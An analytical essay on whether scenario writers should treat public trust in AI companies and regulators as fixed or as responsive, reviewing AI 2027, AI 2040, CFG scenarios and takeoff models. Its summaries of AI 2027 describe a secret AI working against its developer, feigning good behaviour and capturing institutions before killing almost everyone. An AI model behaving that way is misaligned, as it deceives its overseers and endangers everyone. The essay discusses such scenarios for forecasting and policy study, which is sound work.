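# How to model public trust in AI institutions in takeoff scenarios

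## Takeoff scenarios and the meaning of public trust

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about whether it is more likely to last months or many years. Forecasters and governments write scenarios of this period to work out what AI companies, states and ordinary people might do. Many of the quantities in these scenarios are technical, such as computing power or the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves. Public trust in AI institutions (the companies that build advanced AI and the public bodies that oversee it) is harder to fit in, because events in a scenario could plausibly raise or lower it, and a loss of trust could plausibly change what the companies are able to do next. Modelers first have to decide what takeoff involves, what "trust" means, and which institution people are trusting or distrusting.

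### Fast and slow takeoff

There are at least two ways to measure the speed of a takeoff, and they can give different answers about the same future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, describes both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds human performance at virtually everything. He calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades to centuries, moderate if it takes months to years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, uses economic growth. Under his test, as AI Impacts quotes it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even this slow takeoff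 requires growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the world economy's current rate.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse AI is easier to build than a better one, so somebody will build it first, and it will already have transformed the world by the time the better one arrives. People who expect a rapid takeoff put more weight on a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months or weeks. Others think shortages of hardware, data or ideas would delay a takeoff anyway, perhaps for a decade or more after AI can do all the research.

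The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, tracks takeoff as a series of milestones, from an AI that can replace a developer's whole coding staff to superintelligence. Its simulations range from a final stretch lasting months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more computing power arrives. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusted the model's output by judgment and gave a 30 percent chance that the whole takeoff would take less than a year and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than three years. A model of public trust therefore has to make sense over a few months and over many years.

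Speed is only one property of a takeoff. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes it from concentration (one actor ends up with far more powerful AI than anyone else) and from AI-driven feedback loops. A takeoff can be fast while several developers stay level with each other. Concentration could matter a good deal for public trust, since a public angry at a dozen companies lacks the obvious target that one dominant company would provide.

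The more important complication is that the public may not see takeoff happening. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) points out that takeoff speed is the rate at which the intelligence of AI systems changes, and that the world around them may change at a quite different rate. The two measures above can diverge for the same reason. If a developer's systems improve enormously inside the laboratory before anyone outside can use them, takeoff has happened by Bostrom's measure of elapsed time, but the economy, which Christiano's measure tracks, has barely changed. (*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay on a rationalist forum, objects to using economic growth as a stand-in for takeoff speed at all.) Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish takeoff from diffusion, which is how quickly existing capabilities spread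 through the economy. Public opinion mostly follows diffusion, because people react to layoffs, products and news reports, and can't react to a secret system unless somebody leaks it.

### What a scenario forecast is for

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step account of a possible future, written to be plausible and checkable. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a well-known example. Other scenarios are not forecasts. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five contrasting futures without assigning probabilities, because it is meant to help government departments test policies against each one. When the office built its first set in 2023, experts chose five major uncertainties, combined the extremes of each to get 32 combinations, discarded the incoherent ones and voted on the remaining 13. Sarma and colleagues recommend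 using even explicit forecasts as a way to test plans, much as defense planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is.

Writing a scenario out in order exposes gaps that a vague plan hides. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. Partway through, the writers realized that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist yet. They went back and added a crash program to develop it. The writer of a scenario has to keep asking what happens next, and whether every actor is already doing what best serves its interests. The group also runs a four-hour tabletop exercise for 8 to 14 people, and has played more than 30 versions of it, according to the AI Futures Project's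 *About Us* page. It runs the exercise partly because players who follow the incentives of their assigned roles tend to produce stories in which actors serve their own interests. Legislators and voters have incentives too, so the writer should check their behavior as carefully as that of company executives.

Scenarios also have drawbacks. Each follows a single path, and the reader can't easily tell which steps the writer is confident about and which are filler. Detail also makes a future easier to imagine, and people rate easily imagined events as more likely. The review *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) quotes an older judgment that "scenarios are always selective and political", which is hard to dispute. Whether to include public opinion is one of the selections a writer makes.

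### Trust, approval, legitimacy and salience

Trust here means willingness to rely on an institution whose conduct you cannot check. This is close to the definition that *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) takes from the management literature, where trusting someone means accepting vulnerability to them because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. Being unable to check matters because an outside expert who can rerun a company's safety tests doesn't need to trust the company's account of them, while almost everyone else does.

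Approval is a judgment of how well an institution is doing. Pollsters often summarize it as net approval, the share who approve minus the share who disapprove. Legitimacy is the belief that an institution has the right to make its decisions. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and surveys often measure it by asking people to name the country's most important problem.

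These four often move together, which is why people run them together, but any two of them can separate.

- Trust and salience: plenty of borrowers may doubt that credit-reporting agencies handle their data properly, and hardly any of them would name the agencies as the country's most important problem.
- Trust and approval: a patient can be delighted with what an AI company has done for medicine and still not believe what it says about its own safety record.
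- Approval and legitimacy: after an ordinary election, supporters of the losing side disapprove of a government whose right to govern they accept.
- Trust and legitimacy: someone might consider a laboratory's engineers honest and careful, and also hold that no private company has the right to decide when to release a system that could replace millions of workers.
- Approval and salience: a company's net approval can sit at minus 20 for years while the issue climbs from nowhere to the top of people's concerns, because layoffs have reached people who disliked the company all along.
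- Legitimacy and salience: many people, if asked, would say that an unelected technical committee has no business setting rules that bind them, and then not think about the committee again.

The model that Lai and colleagues built uses a single variable for both trust and attention. This has the odd result that more trust leads to more intense controversy later, because people who rely heavily on a system notice when it fails. The researchers acknowledge that they have mixed the quality of trust with the intensity of attention, and leave separating them to future work. Combining them would be a problem in a takeoff scenario, because the model could not distinguish distrust that nobody acts on from distrust that decides elections.

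Trust may return quickly after a scandal because the institution repaired what it had broken, or because complaints faded without any remedy. Recovery time, the time it takes for most of the lost trust to return, is therefore weak evidence of whether the institution deserves that trust.

### Trust in whom

"Trust in AI" can refer to trust in the products, the companies that make them, the people who run those companies, or the government as regulator. In *Conditional Values*, a study of attitudes to AI in 24 countries, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) argue that trust in an AI system's competence, trust in technology companies and trust in government regulators are not interchangeable. They also distinguish between willingness to use AI, willingness to hand decisions over to it, and the view that it is good for society. A person may use a chatbot every day and rely on its answers, yet want much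 less AI in the world. A modeler who treated rising use as rising trust in the companies would misjudge that person's attitudes.

Trust in one object can even rise because trust in another has fallen. Flanders and Nungsari describe two routes by which people might come to favor AI. Some may be confident that legitimate institutions will govern it responsibly. Others may think existing institutions are corrupt or incompetent and see machines as a cleaner alternative. For the second route, Flanders and Nungsari cite experimental evidence from content moderation that distrust of humans can increase trust in AI. Their own survey data can't show which route people took. But if both exist, a scandal in a government agency could raise or lower trust in AI products depending on the country, and a model with one trust variable could represent only one of these effects.

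Trust in company leaders needs separate treatment because leaders can leave. If a chief executive lies about an accident, the board can replace them, and some of the distrust may go too. A company whose products keep failing can't reduce distrust this way. Trust in the regulator matters mostly in combination with trust in the others. For people who distrust the companies but trust the regulator, the obvious demand is more regulation. People who distrust both may prefer a blunter measure that requires less faith in officials, such as a ban or a local refusal to host a data center.

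### Fixed background and responsive variable

Suppose a town wants to know whether widening a road will shorten the drive to work. A planner assumes that 10,000 cars a day will use the road, finds that the wider road carries them easily, and predicts a permanently faster commute. This planner treats the number of cars as a fixed background, a quantity that the modeler sets in advance and that events in the scenario do not change (economists call it exogenous). A second planner notices that a faster road attracts people who used to take the train, and that the extra cars slow the road again, which puts some drivers off. This planner treats the number of cars as a responsive variable, a quantity that events change and that changes later events in turn (endogenous). Both planners can safely treat the weather as fixed, because widening the road will not affect it.

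A fixed background can change over time. If the first planner assumed that traffic would grow by 2 percent every year, traffic would still be a fixed background, because it would grow at the same rate whether or not the town widened the road. Similarly, writing a steady decline in public trust from 2027 to 2030 into a scenario does not make trust responsive. Trust is responsive if a change in the events of 2028, such as adding a serious accident, would change the level of trust in 2029, and that difference would then alter something else in the scenario.

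The modeler chooses whether to hold a quantity fixed or let it depend on trust, and the same quantity can be treated either way. Lai and colleagues first hold the background rate of AI controversies constant and then, in an extension, let it depend on trust. There can be good reasons to hold something fixed. The Government Office for Science deliberately left any UK government policy response out of its five scenarios, because a department can't easily test its own policy against a future that already contains one. The office acknowledges that this is a limitation, because societal trust could prove to be one of the most important influences on AI adoption, particularly if it led to significant government intervention, which the scenarios exclude.

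### The causal chain

If trust responds to events, its effects form a feedback loop. Events change trust and salience, which influence politics. Politics then changes what developers can do, which affects later events.

Suppose an insurer replaces most of its claims staff with AI agents, and a month later an agent from the same developer deletes patient records at a hospital. The deletion causes a trust shock, a sudden fall in trust after an identifiable event. Salience also rises, and together these changes give politicians something to gain from campaigning on AI, so candidates start to do so. A legislature requires developers to get approval before releasing certain systems, and a county refuses permission for a data center. Both the approval requirement and the refusal are binding constraints, meaning laws, orders, court rulings or local refusals that developers must obey and that change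 what they can build or release. The developer postpones its next release. Hospitals then have fewer agents on their systems than they otherwise would, some layoffs come later or not at all, and the public reacts to these new events.

Any link in the loop can fail. Distrust with low salience gives politicians little reason to act, and high salience without distrust might lead them to subsidize AI instead of restricting it. A constraint may also target the wrong activity. Sarma and colleagues list public resistance, labor opposition and political backlash among the forces that could slow the spread of AI through the economy, and a law that delays public release would slow that spread without affecting research inside the laboratories. It is also unclear whether the loop reduces or amplifies distrust. Rules that prevent accidents would tend to calm the public and take pressure off politicians,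 but rules that companies visibly evade could make the next scandal worse.

Each step also takes time. The regulatory lag is the time between a change in public opinion and the resulting binding constraint. Whether the loop can matter depends on how this lag compares with the length of the takeoff. A takeoff that is fast on Bostrom's scale would end before a legislature could hold a hearing. Christiano's slow takeoff includes a four-year doubling of output, a period that in the United States would include two House elections and one presidential election.

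## How published scenarios handle public opinion

Scenario writers often treat public opinion as a scripted event, rather than as a fixed background or a responsive variable. The writer decides that opinion will turn at a certain date, and perhaps what the turn will lead to, without stating a rule that connects the two. A scripted event can read exactly like a responsive variable, because in both cases a scandal breaks and people get angry. But if the scandal were half as bad, a model with a responsive variable would calculate a new level of trust, whereas a scripted event would have to be rewritten by hand.

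### Opinion in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the race to build advanced AI. The public first plays a part in late 2026, when AI has started to take jobs, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. The protest has no effect, and meanwhile the Defense Department quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain.

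In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a cheap AI worker that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. The company's net approval is minus 35 percent (25 percent approve, 60 percent disapprove and 15 percent are unsure), even though the product sells very well and one American in ten considers an AI a close friend. By August, net approval is approaching minus 40 percent. The White House knows that AI is deeply unpopular, but officials believe they will lose catastrophically to China if they stop. They placate the public with job training and unemployment insurance, point to a booming stock market, and concentrate on winning the race. Public distrust reaches politicians and produces a policy in this scenario, but the policy isn't a binding constraint on OpenBrain.

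Public trust falls most sharply in October 2027, when a whistleblower leaks an internal memo to the *New York Times* warning that Agent-4, a secret AI system that now does most of OpenBrain's research, may be working against the company. The backlash is massive, Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to it, and Congress issues subpoenas. Many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Unemployment has risen by only 1 percent over the year and is well within its historical range, so in this story the scandal does more than job losses to turn people against AI.

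The White House responds by amending its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. AI 2027 gives three motives for this: the AI may be misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend), a private company is becoming too powerful, and ordinary concerns such as job loss. Public anger presumably contributed, but officials were already nervous before the leak. Officials also consider replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but back off after intense protests by the company's employees, whereas the much larger march in Washington does not change any decision.

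### Who decides at the branch point

*AI 2027* splits into two storylines when the Oversight Committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. Worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that Agent-4 may be misaligned and that the whole project depends on it. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. In the scenario's account of the debate, nobody mentions the public.

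In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down, which the AI Futures Project attributes to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment. If the same ten people vote in both endings, the outcomes differ by a net switch of two votes.

Public opinion affects the decisive vote in only one ending. The same leak, the same backlash and the same 20 percent come before both votes, so opinion can't explain why the committee votes differently unless its members give it different weight in the two endings. The order in which the team wrote the endings probably accounts for the difference. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then wanted a more hopeful ending, and asked what would most likely leave humans in control if the story started from the same point. That ending required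 the vote to go the other way, and public pressure was a reasonable explanation.

After the race vote, the public has even less effect. China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and most Americans support negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop while winning, and the race continues. Trust then rises. By mid-2028, AI systems inside the government are managing job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced, and in 2029 confidence grows each week that the AI does nothing treacherous. This trust is mistaken, because the AI is waiting until it can safely kill almost everyone, and it does so in 2030. The public responds to events quite sensibly in the story, but it can't change them because the AI has already captured the political institutions.

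The slowdown ending gives voters a larger role. The vote does not placate the public, AI tops Gallup's list of the country's biggest problems for the first time, and Congress passes some payments for displaced workers. By the primaries of March 2028, AI is the main thing on people's minds, and most want it to stop. The vice president campaigns on having prevented dangerous superintelligence. Every candidate promises to be tough on OpenBrain's leaders and to deliver some combination of safety and winning the race with China. Despite the public opposition, the project builds a superintelligence in April.

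The election does influence one decision. The committee controls an AI that could be the world's best campaign adviser, and it gives both major parties equal access. It does this partly out of idealism and partly because of the threat of whistleblowing, but it also expects that Congress, the public and the courts would react badly if it seemed to be choosing the winner. This concern about legitimacy can affect the decision even if polls don't change.

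In AI 2027, OpenBrain's net approval in March 2028 is about minus 20, roughly 20 points better than in August, although AI is more salient than ever. The scenario doesn't explain the recovery. The slowdown is the obvious candidate, but a modeler would want to know whether it caused the gain or people had simply got used to the company.

The AI Futures Project doesn't specifically explain why public opinion has so little effect in its scenario. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, and it drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The plot suggests two reasons. One is that the executive branch holds the power, and in early 2027 OpenBrain regards it as "basically the only actor that can stop them now". In July, rival companies lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because the president already supports the company. The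 other is that the public has little time to influence policy. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, two months after the public learns that Agent-4 exists, so if regulation took longer than that, the backlash wouldn't affect the outcome.

### The 2028 election in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Its authors put the chance of this plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo.

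Opinion acts mainly through the presidential election of 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, explains that by then everyone can see that AI is the main issue, so the candidates compete with bold agendas and the government puts one of them into practice in 2029. The authors sketch five possibilities:

- Plan A is a coordinated slowdown, with a deal between the United States and China.
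- Plan B is to sabotage China's projects and use the time this buys.
- Plan C is to spend the American lead on safety, roughly as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.
- Plan D is to race to superintelligence.
- Plan S is to shut everything down.

In this story, high salience makes some drastic policy very likely but doesn't determine which one. The story uses Plan A because its authors recommend it.

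Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of *AI 2040*, explains that the scenario stipulates extra foresight and determination for America and has it make only good choices. Other countries have to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when they have an incentive to. The scenario therefore exempts only American politics from realism, which makes it very weak evidence about how American voters would behave. The exemption is defensible in a recommendation, since there would be little point in advising a government and then predicting that it will ignore the advice. The UK Government Office for Science left policy responses out of its scenarios for a similar reason.

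The scenario takes public consent into account when choosing policies. It rejects Plan S partly because public support seems hard to win, and it aims to give the public some of the benefits along the way. Only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, which seems likely to provoke a revolt, but a payment to every citizen makes up for this. According to Alexander, the payment starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. The most disruptive industry stays inside special economic zones, so nobody lives next door to a gigantic factory. Voters, politicians and journalists also rely on trustworthy AI forecasters, which is the scenario's explanation for the political will behind the rest of the plan. These features are sensible, but they don't show a modeler how angry people would be if the payment were a tenth as large.

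Several critics attacked the politics of *AI 2040*. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the scenario assumes political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028, including the close link between AI policy and China. The commenter expects cruder politics. If AI is the most salient issue, politicians will try to outdo each other and the simplest drastic proposal will win, which may well be a government takeover of the companies. The commenter's example is Prohibition, which America adopted even though many of the people regulating alcohol probably disliked it. The commenter is guessing, but does explain how an issue's salience would determine which policy wins, which the scenario's election does not. Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubted that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centers in their country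 in 2030, however good the economics were. Mowshowitz thinks this part of the problem is not especially hard as long as the economics work out.

Richard Ngo, who critiqued the plan while the team was developing it, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. The team has published a supplement that separates the two. Anyone borrowing the 2028 election for a model should check whether each political step is a goal or is there for realism.

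### A backlash in the Centre for Future Generations scenarios

The European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published *The future of AI*, also called *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, which contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop it. Public opinion is not one of the variables, although CFG warns in the study's summary that many people underestimate how much society may resist.

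Public resistance appears in an ending called "Decentralised mayhem". In 2027 a company releases a powerful model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) anyone can download. Civil society groups ask for regulation, but governments refuse because public services depend on such models. In December a research collective removes the model's safeguards. Hackers use the uncensored versions to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments, disinformation spreads, and trust in digital news erodes. Few people distinguish between companies that publish their weights and those that don't, so outrage turns against the whole AI industry. Protests break out in major capitals. By mid-2028 the United States, the European Union and China have banned the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

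The scenario appears to show a trust shock leading to a binding constraint, with a regulatory lag of about half a year. But it is unclear whether the protests caused the ban. Between the two, attackers compromise thousands of American servers, and the government does billions of dollars of damage by shutting them down. Security officials might have demanded the same ban even if the public had stayed calm. The ban also fits the public's grievance poorly. People were angry at the whole industry, yet the companies that keep their weights secret end up selling cyber defenses to small businesses that have no choice but to pay.

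The scenario's other ending, "A bright winter", starts from the same events, except that a very large training run in 2027 disappoints. Progress slows, most people have time to adapt, and there is no comparable backlash. Changing one event therefore changes public trust and later the law, as it would if trust were a responsive variable. But CFG wrote both outcomes by hand, so there is no rule for working out what would happen if the safeguards held until 2029, or if the attacks hit banks but not shops.

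In the "Big AI" scenario, by contrast, public skepticism fades by 2026 as AI systems become indispensable for planning, writing and conversation. Deepfake crises then push the United States toward restricting open models in 2027. AI's usefulness could plausibly win people over while its harms alienate them, so a model would need to include an estimate of how much each effect offsets the other.

### What quantitative takeoff models leave out

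Quantitative models do have explicit rules, so they would be the natural place for a responsive variable. The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* estimates the time between one milestone and the next in two steps. The forecasters first estimate how long the transition would take if only humans worked on the software. They then estimate how much AI automation would speed this up, and shorten the time accordingly. In simplified form:

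time to next milestone = time with human researchers only ÷ average speed-up from AI

If humans alone would need five years and AI makes the work 20 times faster on average, the transition takes three months. Neither estimate includes public opinion. A law that limited computing power for research could lower the speed-up, but the forecaster would have to predict the law separately and adjust the speed-up by hand.

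The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* appears to have no variable for public opinion. GATE, an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, also appears to have none. It links investment in computing power to the share of work that AI can automate, and that share to economic growth.

Models that leave out public opinion in effect hold it fixed. They rely partly on past trends in computing power and research, which developers produced while the public and its representatives mostly let them build what they wanted. Extending those trends assumes that this permission will continue. A user can relax the assumption by lowering the growth of computing power, but has to decide when to do so without guidance from the model.

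### The three treatments side by side

| Work | What moves opinion | What opinion changes | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Fear of job loss, a leaked memo, later the AI's apparent good behavior | Aid for workers, and probably the creation of the committee | Scripted event |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Fear of job loss, a leaked memo | The committee's vote, payments to workers, campaign promises | Scripted event |
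| *AI 2040* | AI's obvious importance by 2028 | The agenda of the 2028 election | Scripted event, with good American decisions stipulated |
| CFG, "Decentralised mayhem" | Hacking and disinformation | Possibly the ban on open models | Scripted event |
| Takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, AI Futures Model, GATE | Nothing | Nothing | Fixed background |

None of these works treats public opinion as a responsive variable. Lai and colleagues' model of AI governance does, but it doesn't model takeoff. The agreement among the scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AI Futures Project wrote two of them and CFG gathered informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*.

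Of the published scenarios, *AI 2027* comes closest to supporting a general rule about how public opinion changes, because it includes numbers. It gives OpenBrain's net approval for July 2027, August 2027 and March 2028, but not for October 2027, when the memo leaks. For that month it gives only the share of people who name AI as the top problem, 20 percent, which measures salience rather than approval. We therefore don't know how far approval fell in the story's largest trust shock before it climbed back to minus 20, so we can't estimate the recovery time either.

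## Deciding whether trust should respond to events

To make trust respond to events, the writer has to choose a measure of trust, estimate how much job losses and accidents would change it, and estimate how often an angry public gets the law it wants. Holding trust fixed avoids this work, and does no harm if the public could not have changed the outcome anyway. The decision therefore depends mostly on whether a backlash could change what developers do in time to affect the outcome.

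### How a backlash could change a takeoff

In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht compares AI with nuclear power, an impressive technology that politics held back. Leicht thinks political support for AI could collapse in several ways. Technology executives have publicly allied themselves with one American party, so the other party may want to undo their gains when it returns to power. A disaster could turn people against AI very quickly. Workers could also block its use, as the longshoremen's union did when it defeated a plan to automate American ports, even though rival countries had already automated theirs. The group AI threatens is richer, much broader and less geographically concentrated than the longshoremen.

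Nuclear power is an imperfect comparison, because neighbors can block a reactor but can't stop a company from copying a trained model to another computer. Data centers are more like reactors, and the evidence on them since Leicht wrote supports him. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centers in the US on November 3, 2026. The prediction about parties looks weaker, because Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes.

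In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, forecasts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He admits that this will sound absurd to most Americans, since AI did not appear in Gallup's latest poll of the most important issues when he wrote. His argument relies on the pace of progress. If the capabilities of the leading models keep doubling every four months, they will double about eight times before the election, a roughly 250-fold gain. (Such a gain might change people's lives by a much smaller factor.) He expects job losses, dangerous misuse and government surveillance to affect voters personally. Only 26 percent of voters already feel positive about AI, while 46 percent feel negative. Washington has resisted regulation to stay competitive, which McGuire thinks lets pressure build and makes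 a hasty response to a crisis more likely.

Early evidence from the 2026 midterms went against his forecast. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI was the main influence on 1 percent of votes, the lowest of any option. But when the pollsters asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. People wanted action on AI even though it hardly affected their choice of candidate. The ballot contests show how this can matter even if salience stays low, because people voting on whether to approve a data center don't have to weigh AI against the cost of living, as they do when choosing a senator.

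Salience may not stay low. *Artificial Debates*, a blog that applies social science to AI, predicts that an opportunistic political force will build a professional movement around the existing resentment. The movement would demand a ban rather than careful regulation. The blog cites a British survey in which 69 percent of adults were concerned about AI and 19 percent were excited. If this is right, salience could jump in the month a major party adopts the issue. A model in which salience rises a little with each layoff would not reproduce that jump.

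The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that a backlash could delay advanced AI even without new laws. When people come to see an activity as evil, they shun everyone who takes part in it, and then anyone who does business with them. Miller thinks unemployment, sexual uses of AI or AI-assisted violence could give AI research that reputation. Researchers would move to other well-paid work, investors would sell, and cloud providers, banks and landlords would turn AI companies away. Governments would also find it easier to regulate AI, as they did with chemical weapons and human cloning once most people condemned them.

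Miller was discussing whether advanced AI would arrive by 2043, which gave the backlash twenty years to develop. So far, AI's unpopularity has not driven away investment. McGuire describes AI as both deeply unpopular and the driving force behind the American economy. Stigma would also slow research less once AI systems did most of it, because companies would lose little when human researchers left. A modeler who accepts Miller's argument needs a direct link from trust to staff and investment, because resignations and canceled contracts are not binding constraints.

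### Whether the public would find out in time

The public's response to events could come too late. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander gives a median estimate of four years for AI to go from being able to do 90 percent of knowledge jobs to being smarter than top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields. His median for AI to actually do half of those jobs is ten years. In most of the futures he expects, superhuman AI exists before ordinary AI has finished spreading through offices. If the public waited for mass layoffs before reacting, the decisive research would already be over.

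Companies also keep much of the evidence to themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Neither the assessment's readers nor voters can see that evidence.

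But people can distrust a company without knowing what happens in its laboratories. METR was still able to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Executives have also been warning the public about job losses and other risks, and Mills reports that these warnings have reinforced people's anxieties. People can therefore start to distrust AI companies before any layoffs happen. Secrecy probably affects what people demand more than whether they get angry. They can see data centers but not training methods, so they are more likely to restrict data centers.

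Leicht replies instead that the politics would still matter even if we reached superintelligence quickly. Terrorism and attacks on supply chains could disrupt a takeoff at any stage, and institutions that have lost public confidence may struggle to distribute the benefits of AI afterward. I think this is a good reason to model trust in a scenario about life after superintelligence, but it doesn't show that trust would affect when superintelligence arrives or who controls it.

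### Whether leaders would listen

In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supported a coordinated slowdown, but President Trump rejected it. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his refusal to the view that the United States must win an AI contest with China. If this rivalry can outweigh a request from the industry itself, it can presumably outweigh considerable public anger too.

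Leicht's examples suggest that rivalry does not fully protect a technology from setbacks. The United States and the Soviet Union both had strong military and civilian reasons to want nuclear power, and accidents set it back in both countries. Events can also change a rivalry. Alexander gives a 15 percent chance that talks with China would produce a well-designed pause if the United States sought one today, but a 40 percent chance that the two countries agree on one at some point before it is too late. The higher figure includes the possibility of a disaster or a new administration that wants a deal. In a model, rivalry could raise the level of distrust at which a government acts, and the writer could lower that level if relations with China improved.

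A leader may also ignore the polls. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) reports that 57 percent of Americans gave Trump poor marks for his handling of AI, up 7 points from March, and that 11 percent would want a data center in their community. Trump still called the executives' warnings a hoax. About two weeks later, he and a group of AI company leaders signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Scripps News, 2026).

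We can't tell whether public pressure produced the accord, because the executives had also been asking for oversight. The accord is also only a promise to self-police, which isn't binding. Politicians who were about to face voters provide somewhat better evidence that public opinion influences decisions. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both grew more skeptical of data centers as the midterms approached, according to Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser whom Mills quotes. Mamo read this as a sign of public resistance, though he had not seen the governors' internal polls. A scenario writer should check who makes each decision, since a president in his last term has less to fear from voters than a governor or a county board.

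### Whether the extra guesswork is worth it

Every link from trust to policy requires an estimate of the effect's size, and a bad estimate can add more error than leaving the link out. Suppose a backlash would delay a new model by one month. A writer who guesses nine months is off by eight months, when ignoring the backlash would have put them off by only one.

Public opinion may not respond much to events. In the American polls that *Artificial Debates* cites, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. It was still about 50 percent in June 2025, after two more years of rapid progress.

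But leaving trust out is also a guess, because it assumes that trust has exactly zero effect. Writers already accept a lot of guesswork in the technical parts of a scenario. In August 2026, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance to the amount of acceleration from AI that the group now infers from METR's findings. Nobody removed research speed from the model in response. It makes sense to give the effect of trust a range that includes zero, and to keep the variable only if some value in that range would change the story.

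### A rule for the decision

The writer should begin by naming the outcome that the scenario is meant to predict, such as the date of superintelligence or the unemployment rate in 2035. Public trust could easily matter for one of these and not the other. Then the writer estimates how long politics has to affect that outcome:

political window = date after which politics no longer matters − date of the first visible effects

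If the regulatory lag is longer than this window, constraints will arrive too late and trust can usually stay in the fixed background. (If opinion itself takes months to shift after the first effects, the writer should add those months to the lag.)

Both dates require judgment. Alexander defines a point of no return as the moment when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Politics could stop mattering earlier, for instance if one company gained enough influence over the government to block any law. The starting date can be much earlier than the takeoff, because people react to data centers, chatbots and the first job losses. A six-month takeoff might follow several years of growing distrust.

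If the lag fits inside the window, the next step is to run the scenario with trust at its lowest plausible level and again at its highest. If the outcome is the same, trust can stay fixed. If the outcome differs, the writer still has to check whether events in the story could move trust far enough to change the outcome. Suppose a legislature will halt new data centers only if the industry's net approval falls below minus 50. Approval starts at minus 20, and the worst accident in the scenario would reduce it to minus 35. The level of trust matters, but it can stay fixed at minus 20 because the accident would not lead to a halt. If the accident would reduce approval to minus 55, trust has to respond to events.

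Public opinion can still have some effect despite a long lag, because people act on what they expect the public to do. The committee in *AI 2027* did this when it shared its AI with both parties. A writer who holds trust fixed should still look for decisions like this one.

### A takeoff of under a year

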